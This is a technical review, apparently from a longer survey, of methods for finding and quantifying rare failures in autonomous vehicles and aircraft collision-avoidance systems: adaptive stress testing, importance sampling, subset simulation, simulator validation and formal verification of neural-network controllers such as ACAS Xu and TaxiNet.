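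The researchers then worked backwards from each group to a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The patterns were strongest just before the collision, so engineers know which moments to examine first.

These groups are an incomplete list of the truck's weaknesses. The three strongest patterns accounted for only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road, and all 300 collisions came from one trained agent and partly reflect its particular behavior. For example, the agent first added unnecessary errors to the right, although the collisions required errors to the left.

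Warner and colleagues also conclude that errors along the road affect the outcome more, because they vary more between collisions. The opposite could be true, because if every collision has the same errors across the road, a collision may require those errors. Rerunning the collisions with each kind of error removed in turn would help settle this.

For diffusion-based sampling, the researchers checked whether the truck could have stopped. The braking it needs is roughly the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, a gap of 12 metres requires braking at 6 metres per second squared, while a gap of 9 metres requires 8. The researchers set the truck's limit at 7 metres per second squared. They classed four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because they required harder braking than this, and the other five as planner failures.

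That split depends on when the danger began. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, but the time to collision had already fallen below 1.5 seconds about two seconds earlier. Two seconds of braking at the limit would reduce the truck's speed by 14 metres per second, and the typical closing speed at impact was about 11 metres per second. The truck might therefore have avoided some of the "unavoidable" collisions by braking at the first sign of danger. In the five planner failures, the planner was working from a false position, so better sensing might prevent them more effectively than a new planner.

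### Thousands of copies of one fault

Warner and colleagues warn that adaptive stress testing is prone to mode collapse, in which the agent finds one kind of failure and keeps repeating it. The reward encourages this because slightly varying a known failure is more likely to succeed than searching for a new one.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. They counted a failure when the length of a turn disagreed with its geometry by more than 10 feet. In 5,000 runs each, adaptive stress testing found 4,394 failures and random sampling found five. But many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly, so they may represent only a few faults. To find more varied failures, testers can reward the search agent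 for failures unlike its earlier ones, or use a method better suited to finding variety, such as diffusion-based sampling.

The search also found failures with waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. But when Moss and colleagues sampled 5,000 routes from a database of real airways and airport procedures, none caused a failure. The developers still had to judge whether a crew would ever enter a flight plan that could cause one.

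### Choosing what to search for

The definition of failure matters as much as the search method. Koren and colleagues counted every collision as a failure, but the pedestrian was to blame in two of their three scenarios, so the car's designers had nothing to fix in those cases. In the other scenario, the car did not respond to a pedestrian approaching from the pavement until the person was in the road. The designers could fix that by making the car account for pedestrians on the pavement.

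Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which would require formal rules for assigning blame, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. This would remove many useless results, but also possibly crashes that a careful driver would have prevented by slowing down early.

Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, search simulated drives that ended safely for near misses. Their tool predicts the vehicles' paths to score the risk at each moment, then reruns the seconds around the riskiest moments with small changes, such as a different steering angle for another car. It found 129% more failures than the same procedure applied to random moments. They consider the changes realistic partly because the changes stay within the simulator's limits. This is a weak test, since simulated cars can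 do many things that real drivers almost never do.

Other traffic can also be unrealistic because it is too predictable. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, show a driverless car that avoids a scripted vehicle but collides when a second driverless car replaces it, because each car keeps adjusting to the other. Their search therefore rewards many varied interactions between driverless cars. It produced a wider variety than an earlier tool, although more variety does not guarantee more dangerous interactions.

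### What practitioners want

Engineers at car companies have to decide which of these methods are worth the effort. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research methods to 21 practitioners at one established car company. Two of the four authors work at Volvo Cars. The review focused on end-to-end systems, which use machine learning to go from sensor data to driving decisions without separate hand-designed stages. The methods did not include adaptive stress testing or diffusion-based failure sampling, but several used reinforcement learning or diffusion models.

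The practitioners judged the methods from presentations without trying them, so their answers reflect their interest more than the methods' effectiveness. They already used some techniques that reach rare failures in stages. They particularly liked a method that calculates the hardest situations a car could still physically handle, so testing doesn't waste time on unavoidable crashes. They also welcomed tests with unusually dressed pedestrians, because clothing colours had made their own software miss pedestrians partly or completely. A differential method for comparing software versions suited their need to check each update for new faults.

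They were doubtful about two reinforcement-learning methods that tried to break requirements such as speed limits, because the resulting scenarios could be unrealistic. But they considered another reinforcement-learning method, which coordinates the surrounding traffic, highly relevant. They also questioned a method that alters individual pixels in camera images, because it was unclear whether a real camera would record such changes.

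Practical problems may keep even promising methods from being adopted. Many of the company's test scenarios were recordings of real drives that engineers could not easily alter, while most search methods need to change a scenario thousands of times. Some methods also combined so many tools that they would take considerable work to integrate. The practitioners wanted a common way to compare methods, which Song and colleagues identify as a need for future research.

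### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near mid-air collision in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters. They say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. A longer search would make the result more reassuring, but nobody knows how long is enough.

The 2,000 randomly sampled runs without a collision put a statistical upper limit on how often the truck crashes in that scenario under that noise model. A targeted search that finds no failures does not provide such a limit by itself, because it does not sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur.

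Neither kind of test can reveal failures that the simulator leaves out. Warner and colleagues added errors only to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, so they could not have found a crash in which the truck failed to detect the vehicle.

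## Estimating rare failure probabilities in simulation

Once a search has found that a system can fail, engineers usually want to know how often it will. The 94.6% collision rate in the truck study doesn't measure this, because the search selected the disturbances itself. A probability estimate must weight each disturbance by how often it occurs, and when failures are rare, estimating their probability by direct simulation takes an enormous number of runs.

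Corso and colleagues write the failure probability as an average over the disturbance model:

P_fail = ∫ I(**x**) p(**x**) d**x**

Here I(**x**) is 1 if the disturbances **x** cause a failure and 0 if they don't, so the integral adds up the probability of all the disturbances that cause a failure. For a real vehicle, the only way to find I(**x**) is to run the simulation, and **x** may contain thousands of numbers.

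We can compare the methods on a small invented example. The error x in a drone's altimeter, measured in standard deviations, follows a standard normal distribution. The drone fails whenever x is above 5. The exact failure probability is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about one run in 3.5 million.

### Ordinary Monte Carlo sampling

In ordinary Monte Carlo sampling, engineers draw disturbances from the model, run the simulation with each, and use the fraction of failed runs as their estimate. Each run gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N. As a fraction of p, the standard deviation of the estimate is therefore

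relative error = √[(1 − p) / (Np)].

For small p, the relative error is close to 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. In the altimeter example, that means 100 / (2.87 × 10⁻⁷), or about 350 million runs.

A simulation with 10,000 random inputs needs no more runs than one with a single input, as long as p is the same, because the formula does not include the number of disturbances. But at one second per run, 350 million runs would take 11 years on one computer, or four days on a thousand. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) argues that testing has to keep up with software updates, which may mean a new result every day.

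### Importance sampling

Engineers can make failures common by drawing disturbances from a different distribution, q, and correcting for it afterwards. Multiplying and dividing by q(**x**) leaves the integral unchanged:

P_fail = ∫ I(**x**) [p(**x**)/q(**x**)] q(**x**) d**x**

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q, so N such draws give the estimate

(1/N) Σ I(**x**ᵢ) w(**x**ᵢ), with weights w(**x**) = p(**x**)/q(**x**).

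When the sampling distribution q produces a disturbance a thousand times as often as the true distribution p does, a failure caused by that disturbance counts as a thousandth of a failure. For this weighting to work, q must be able to produce every failure that p can, as Lipkis and Agogino state in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*.

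Suppose an engineer draws the altimeter error x from N(5, 1), a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Half of the runs now fail. The weight of a draw is exp(12.5 − 5x), so a failure at x = 5 adds 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ to the sum, and a failure at x = 6 adds 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

The number of runs needed depends on how much these contributions vary. Their mean square is the integral of p(x)²/q(x) over all x above 5, which works out as

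e²⁵ Φ(−10) ≈ 5.49 × 10⁻¹³,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. Dividing by the square of the true failure probability gives 6.68, and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 5.68 per run. For a relative error of 10%, N must be 5.68/0.01, or about 570. Ordinary sampling needs over 600,000 times as many.

The ideal sampling distribution q is proportional to I(**x**)p(**x**), so it produces only failures, with the same relative frequencies as under p. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. However, constructing this distribution requires knowing the failure probability, which is its normalizing constant.

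### Learning where to sample

In the example, the engineer knew where the failures were. The cross-entropy method is a way to find out. Engineers choose a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with any mean, and look for the member closest to the ideal q. They measure closeness with a quantity called cross-entropy. For this family, the closest member is the one whose mean equals the average failing disturbance under p. Since the first runs probably contain no failures to average, engineers approach them in rounds:

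1. Draw disturbances from the current distribution and run the simulation.
2. Keep the 10% of runs that came closest to failure.
3. Weight each of those by p/q, and move the mean of the distribution to their weighted average.
4. Repeat until the cut-off reaches the failure threshold, then draw a fresh sample for the final estimate.

With large samples, the altimeter example takes four rounds:

| Round | Mean of sampling distribution | Cut-off for the kept runs | New mean |
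|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 5 | 5.19 |

Sampling from N(5.19, 1) also needs about 570 runs, so the method does as well here as the engineer who knew the answer.

Importance sampling does much worse when there are many disturbances. Norden and colleagues point out that failure regions in high dimensions are often discontinuous and that the weights become numerically unstable. Suppose the drone simulation also has 100 disturbances unrelated to the failure, and the learned distribution mistakenly shifts each of them by half a standard deviation. Each shift multiplies the mean square of the weights by e^0.25, or 1.28. Together, the shifts multiply it by 72 billion, so the engineer would need about 48 trillion runs, far more than with ordinary sampling.

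### A confident underestimate

In that case the engineer could tell that something was wrong because the weights would vary wildly, but they would not reveal a missed failure region. Suppose the drone also fails when x is below −4, which raises the true failure probability to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. An engineer who draws 570 samples from N(5, 1) will still get an estimate of about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ with an apparent error of 10%, although the true value is more than 100 times higher.

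The estimator is still unbiased, because N(5, 1) can produce a value below −4. This happens with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ per run, and such a run would have a weight of at least 10¹⁴. Almost every engineer who used the method would therefore get the wrong answer, even though the estimates would average out to the right one over an enormous number of repetitions.

Lipkis and Agogino at NASA saw a milder form of this when they used adaptive stress testing to find failures and importance sampling to estimate their probability. Their estimates were consistently too low if they stopped the learning too early. The fully trained version did well on a simple test in which an aircraft drifts in gusty wind and fails if it lands too far to either side of the runway's centre line. After 25,000 training episodes and 10 million further runs, they estimated the failure probability as 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with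 a standard deviation of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, compared with an exact value of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Ordinary sampling would have produced an average of one failure per 2.5 trillion runs. However, the simulated aircraft took no action to correct its path, so the test is little guide to how well the method would work on complicated control software.

The usual precaution is to keep drawing some disturbances from the original distribution. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this because it chooses tests with a neural network trained on a stand-in that may fail in different places from the real system. The paper claims that these draws guarantee coverage of every failure state with probability one, but that holds only if testing continues indefinitely. If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution,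 the drone's second failure region will turn up about once in 316,000 draws, and a region with a probability of one in 10 million once in 100 million.

Lipkis and Agogino also suggest a separate batch of ordinary runs to put an upper limit on what the sampler missed. For the drone, a million ordinary runs would contain about 32 failures, which would make the mistake obvious.

### Subset simulation

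Subset simulation, which Norden and colleagues call multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones whose probabilities are easy to estimate. If a tenth of all runs pass a first danger level, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for six levels, the chance of passing all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The method does not require engineers to choose a family of distributions.

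In the altimeter example, x itself can be the danger score. The procedure with 1,000 samples is:

1. Draw 1,000 values from the original distribution, run the simulation with each, and sort the results. The top 100 are above roughly 1.28, which becomes the first level.
2. Discard the other 900 and replace them with copies of the top 100.
3. Move each copy by a small random step. If the step would take it below the current level, leave it where it was. Otherwise, accept the step if the new value is more likely under the original distribution. If it is less likely, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
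4. Sort the values again, set the next level at the new top 100, and repeat.

The third step uses a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo to keep the samples within the dangerous region, in the proportions in which they would naturally occur there. At the third level, where the threshold is 3.09, a step from 3.2 to 3.4 has a likelihood ratio of 0.52, so the algorithm accepts it about half the time. It always rejects a step from 3.2 to 3.0, because 3.0 is below the threshold.

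The six levels are at about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. About 28.7% of the values above 4.75 are also above 5, which gives the correct estimate of 0.287 × 10⁻⁶. If the samples at each level were independent, a 10% error would take about 36,000 runs. This is far more than the 570 needed with a well-placed sampling distribution, but about 10,000 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs. The method also scales well to rarer failures, because a failure that is ten times as rare adds only one more level.

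The samples are not independent, though, because copies start out identical and are still close together after one small step. If 1,000 correlated values carry as much information as 100 independent ones, the relative error in the example rises from 24% to 75%. Taking more steps between levels reduces the correlation, but each step requires another simulation. When failures lie in separate regions, small steps may never cross the gap between them, so a region that loses all its samples by chance may not be sampled again.

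A poor danger score is a worse problem because extra runs can't correct it. If the drone also fails below −4 and the score is still x, the first round discards every negative value. The later rounds run correctly but return 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which leaves out the failures below −4. A score based on the distance to the nearer of the two thresholds would have kept both regions. In driving, a score based on the smallest gap to another vehicle would rate a car that passes 1 metre from parked vans as more dangerous than one that brakes hard from 70 mph and stops 2 metres behind a lorry. Time to collision would be a better score.

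The practitioners in Song and colleagues' review already use such methods, and they named the large number of variables in each scenario as a key limitation.

### OpenPilot on a simulated highway

Norden and colleagues applied these methods to OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system for highways. They had no connection with the company and treated the software as a black box. In each run, OpenPilot drove one of six cars on about a kilometre of simulated highway for up to 10 seconds. The disturbance model varied the weather, the cars' starting positions and speeds, and the behaviour of the other five drivers. The danger score was the shortest time to collision, and a score below 0.1 seconds counted as a failure, whether or not the cars touched.

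About one run in 10,000 failed. A run covers about 200 metres at 20 metres per second, so Norden and colleagues converted this rate to one failure per 1,250 miles.

Splitting alone reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of ordinary runs, but ordinary sampling was better for events more common than about one in 1,000. The team then trained a normalising flow on the failures that splitting had found. A normalising flow is a neural network that turns simple random numbers into realistic samples and gives the probability density of each one, which importance sampling needs for its weights. The combined method had about a hundredth of the variance of ordinary sampling, even counting the runs spent on splitting. The reference value came from about 160,000 ordinary runs, which at this failure rate would contain only about 16 failures, so it has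 an error of around 25%.

The failures fell into four groups, depending on whether there was bright sun or rain and whether the cars' speeds were similar or very different. In one crash, direct sunlight blinded the camera. The perception software correctly assigned a large uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planning software used that uncertainty poorly and made the car accelerate into the one ahead. Neither part failed badly by itself, so testing them separately would probably have missed the problem.

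The rate of one failure per 1,250 miles applies to the software in this simulator and probably not to cars on the road. OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles by then, which would mean more than 8,000 failures at that rate, yet Norden and colleagues note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Most cars with OpenPilot had radar, which the simulator could not model, and a human driver who was supposed to take over. The disturbance model may also have produced difficult traffic more often than real highways do.

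### Training traffic to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to act as an importance sampler. The other cars drive normally until a critical moment, when one of them makes a dangerous move with a probability that a neural network has learned. If real drivers would cut in at such a moment once in 10,000 times and the trained car does so half the time, the run's weight is multiplied by 1/5,000.

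Training such a network is hard because almost nothing in ordinary traffic is relevant to crashes. The researchers therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined up the rest. They call this "dense" learning. In a preliminary experiment, where the network was trained only to cause crashes, they removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, but made no progress when trained on the full data.

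For the probability estimates, they rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the estimate instead of for causing crashes. They then counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
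| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

In the last two rows, a real car drove around an empty track while its software received simulated traffic.

On the 400-metre highway, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often in trained traffic as in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the crash rates agreed with those from 234 million ordinary runs, which is good evidence for the overall rate. Feng and colleagues also report agreement for each of four crash types, but this is much weaker evidence because the ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes in total.

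The track results are harder to check because nobody can drive a real car through 21 million ordinary tests. A sampler that misses a failure region also converges quickly, so the very small number of tests is not by itself evidence that the estimate is accurate.

In one experiment, the team tried a version that collected its training data in the traffic it was currently learning to produce. Crashes became much more frequent during training, which looked like success, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. The version that worked collected its data with a fixed policy.

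The same research group has since developed a "Driving Intelligence Test" and tried it in the field. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) pairs it with a "Driver Licensing Test".

### A guarantee from a limited number of runs

The error margins above are approximations that engineers calculate from the same runs as the estimate, which is why they look so good when the sampler has missed something. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that holds for any number of runs. They draw a share α of the disturbances from a learned distribution and the rest from the original one, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). Then, with confidence 1 − β,

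P_fail ≤ Z + √[2V ln(2/β) / N] + 7W ln(2/β) / [3(N − 1)],

where Z is the weighted estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results.

The method was tested on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs and β set to one in a million, the limit on the quadrotor's failure probability was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary sampling. The true value, estimated from 100 million ordinary runs, was about 0.0137. The learned distribution missed some failures, but the draws from the original distribution made up for this.

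Both of these systems fail about 1% of the time, and the guarantee is much less useful for rare failures. In the original altimeter example, with α at one half and 95% confidence, the last term is about 17/N, so it takes 60 million runs to make that term as small as the failure probability itself. The limit is then about twice the true value. Ordinary sampling would typically achieve the same with about 20 million runs.

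A better proof could improve these numbers but couldn't bring them close to 570. Unless engineers know something about where the failures are, only the draws from the original distribution can reveal a region that the learned distribution has missed. A million of those draws will usually miss a region with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷.

### A 10% error in the disturbance model

All of these calculations assume that the disturbance model is correct. In the altimeter example, if the real standard deviation of the error is 1.1 instead of 1, the probability of exceeding 5 rises almost tenfold, from 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.74 × 10⁻⁶. If the standard deviation is 0.9, the probability falls to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, about a twentieth of the original value.

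An engineer who estimated the standard deviation from 50 altimeter readings would typically be wrong by about 10%. Estimating the failure probability to within 10% would take about 34,000 independent readings, and would work only if the errors are normally distributed. A Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, looks much like a normal curve in its central part but produces values above 5 about 400 times as often.

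More simulation does not reduce this kind of error, but engineers can find out how large it might be. Lipkis and Agogino mention that importance sampling also lets engineers analyse hypothetical changes to the disturbance model after the simulations have run. An engineer can reweight the same 570 runs using a standard deviation of 1.1 and estimate the new probability without rerunning the simulation.

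Comparisons between two systems are less sensitive to the assumed standard deviation. Suppose a new version of the drone fails only when x is above 5.2. If the standard deviation is 1, the new version fails 65% less often than the old one. If it is 1.1, both versions fail roughly ten times as often as before, but the new one still fails 58% less often than the old one. For the same reason, the estimated percentage by which ACAS X reduces near mid-air collisions is probably more reliable than any estimate of how often they will happen.

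### Encounter models from radar data

For aircraft collision avoidance, the most important part of the disturbance model is how the two aircraft fly. To build an encounter model from radar data, engineers smooth the recorded tracks and calculate each aircraft's speed, turn rate and climb rate at every moment. They divide each quantity into ranges, then count how often each combination occurs and how often an aircraft moves from one range to another in the next second. If the data contain 50,000 seconds of level flight in some altitude band, and an aircraft began to climb after 100 of those seconds, the model gives a 0.2% chance per second of starting a climb.

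Seven quantities with ten ranges each have 10 million possible combinations, which are too many to count individually, and most will never appear in the data. Modellers therefore use a Bayesian network, which assumes that each quantity depends directly on only a few others. If each depends on at most two, seven tables of no more than 1,000 entries each are enough. The simulator generates encounters by drawing from these tables and from the counts of changes.

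The model can then produce combinations that no radar recorded. This is necessary because mid-air collisions are so rare that the recordings contain hardly any. But the estimated probability of an unrecorded combination depends on which quantities the model treats as linked. Suppose 1% of aircraft are turning at a given moment and 1% are climbing steeply. If the model treats the two as independent, it will estimate that one aircraft in 10,000 is doing both. If half of the steeply climbing aircraft are turning after take-off, the true figure is one in 200.

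Radar data also include pilots' reactions to controllers and existing warning systems. A model of what happens without a warning has to separate out those reactions.

### Checking a driving simulator against logs

Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search algorithm can correct for an unrealistic simulator, and they describe validating traffic models as an open research question. Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their results agree on average with simulated ordinary traffic, which they built from real driving data and take to represent the real world. They varied mainly road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, and left out conditions such as weather. The practitioners in Song and colleagues' review rated the credibility of simulation 4.2 out of 5 for importance and urgency, behind only two questions about end-to-end systems. The new UN rules require manufacturers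 to show that their test environments are credible.

Engineers check how a driving simulator models the vehicle's motion by feeding it recorded steering and braking commands and comparing the simulated path with the real one. They check the simulated sensors by recreating a recorded scene and testing whether the perception software detects the same objects, with similar errors, as it did on the road.

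Traffic is harder to simulate because other drivers react to the test vehicle. Suppose a recording contains a car travelling 15 metres behind the test vehicle. Engineers replay it with new software that brakes at 4 metres per second squared where the old software kept a steady speed. The car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the test vehicle after 2.7 seconds, although a real driver would have braked. To avoid such false collisions, engineers replace the recorded cars with simulated drivers, but then they have to show that those drivers behave realistically.

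Researchers can check whether simulated traffic is realistic by letting it run freely and comparing its speeds, gaps and near misses with recordings they did not use to build it. According to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a page from a University of Michigan research centre, the data behind simulations for the university's test track come from intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, where sensors classify each road user and measure its speed and direction.

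Such recordings can be used to check how often a simulator produces near misses, but they contain too few crashes to check its crash rate well. Feng and colleagues put the crash rate of average US drivers at about 1.9 per million miles. A million miles of recordings might contain 400 near misses, enough to measure their frequency to within about 5%, but only about two crashes. Engineers who validate a simulator against these recordings have to assume that if it produces the right number of near misses, the right share of them become crashes.

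## What mathematical proof can rule out

Sampling can miss a small failure region however carefully engineers weight the results. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that no input in a stated set, even an infinite one, makes the system break a stated property. Engineers need a precise description of the system, the set and the property, but they don't need to know how likely each input is, so an error in the disturbance model's probabilities can't affect the result.

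### Bounds on a tiny network

Many neural networks consist of layers of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Suppose a drone corrects its course with an invented network that has two ReLUs. The input x is the drone's sideways offset, from 0 to 2 metres, and the output y is the correction in degrees:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

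Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could produce. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on y is 2 − 0 = 2. The proof fails even though y never exceeds 1, which it reaches at an offset of 1 metre and then holds.

The bound is loose because it combines values that never occur together. An h₁ of 2 requires an offset of 2 metres, while an h₂ of 0 requires an offset of 1 metre or less. This looseness can prevent the engineer from proving a true property, but any property the engineer does prove still holds.

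Splitting the input into pieces tightens the bounds:

| Offset x | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The three pieces cover every offset, and y cannot exceed 1.5 in any of them, which completes the proof. Proving a limit of 1.1 would take ten pieces between 1 and 2 metres, because a piece of width w there gives an upper bound of 1 + w. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing the range of each of five inputs into ten makes 100,000 boxes, and halving the range of each pixel in a 128-pixel image makes about 3 × 10³⁸.

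The engineer can instead split the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active. Beyond 1 metre both are active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Within each case, the rest is linear algebra. But 300 ReLUs can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of those combinations when checking neural networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises turns, using a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and uses the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft to score five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the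 lowest score.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities, and searches for an input that breaks the property. It stores the values before and after each ReLU separately, allows them to be inconsistent, and fixes the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after five fixes. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the property.

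The team checked ten properties:

| Property | Requirement | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the clear-of-conflict score stays below a threshold | Proved on 41 networks, unfinished on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | In similar conditions, clear of conflict never has the worst score | Proved on 1, broken on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never clear of conflict | Both proved on 42 | 11 hours |
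| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | Consistent advice in particular regions, such as a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | Each proved on 1 | 89 hours |
| 7 | With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | Unfinished on 1 | No result |
| 8 | With large vertical separation after a weak left, the advisory is weak left or clear of conflict | Broken on 1 | 11 hours |

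The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault. The network's output differed from the lookup table, as simulations had also suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 violations of property 2 arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The team later judged this behavior acceptable, which meant the property was wrong.

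### Verification tools in 2026

Researchers now compare such tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Each question had a 116-second limit, so the whole set could take at most six hours. Reluplex's completed runs on a slightly smaller set took about ten days. Part of the speedup comes from newer hardware, since the leading tools run on graphics processors.

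Tools can also handle much larger networks if the set of inputs is small. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each property concerned small changes to between one and all of the pixels in a single image. The best tool answered only 38 of 60 questions about other image classifiers, though the proposer had selected those questions partly for their difficulty.

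The results on traffic signs are more discouraging for driverless cars. Each of the 45 questions was whether limited changes to an image's pixels could change which sign a network recognised. No tool proved any image safe from such changes, and α,β-CROWN found changes that altered the recognised sign in 36 cases.

Verification software can itself be faulty. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from Agate, which its developer describes as a work in progress, but even α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs. A smaller program could then check each step of a proof, so engineers would not have to trust the complicated search that found it.

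### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Proving that ACAS Xu will turn when an intruder is directly ahead doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss each other, because the turn may be too late or the next advisory may reverse it. Reachability analysis covers the whole encounter. It starts with a set of possible states, finds every command the network could give in them, and computes every state the aircraft could be in a moment later. Repeating this gives all the states the aircraft and its controller could enter. If none is unsafe, the encounter is safe. To keep the calculation manageable, tools usually enlarge each set slightly, so an overlap with the unsafe states may be a false alarm.

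In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer used reachability analysis to verify two open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X. For the ACAS Xu networks themselves, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that a collision was impossible from every starting state.

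Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed that the networks could not be proven safe because their commands can lead to near mid-air collisions. They worked backwards from the collisions. For each group of unsafe states, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and checked whether the network would have given the command that led there. They repeated this until they ran out of earlier states or reached a starting position more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) away, beyond the system's range. To make the search finite, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. When they found a path to a collision, they used finer rounding until they found near mid-air collisions that also occurred with the original networks, without rounding.

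Bak and Tran assumed easy conditions for ACAS Xu: perfect sensors, an ownship that obeyed every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. These assumptions make the counterexamples more damaging, since a real system has to handle such simple encounters and much harder ones. The same assumptions would weaken a proof of safety. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe after restricting the ownship's speed, but the proof doesn't cover an intruder that turns.

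Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. A full proof would have to enlarge the sets to cover the motion between checks, which they say is possible.

### Taxiing by camera

A controller that uses a camera is harder to verify because nobody can write down the set of all images that look like a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for a research version of TaxiNet, a Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft. A neural network receives a 128-pixel grey image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A simple formula converts these two estimates into a steering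 angle.

The team trained a second network, called a generator, to imitate the camera. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two extra numbers that represent other variations, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller produces one network with four inputs instead of 128. The analysis then had four steps:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree across.
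2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network could produce.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

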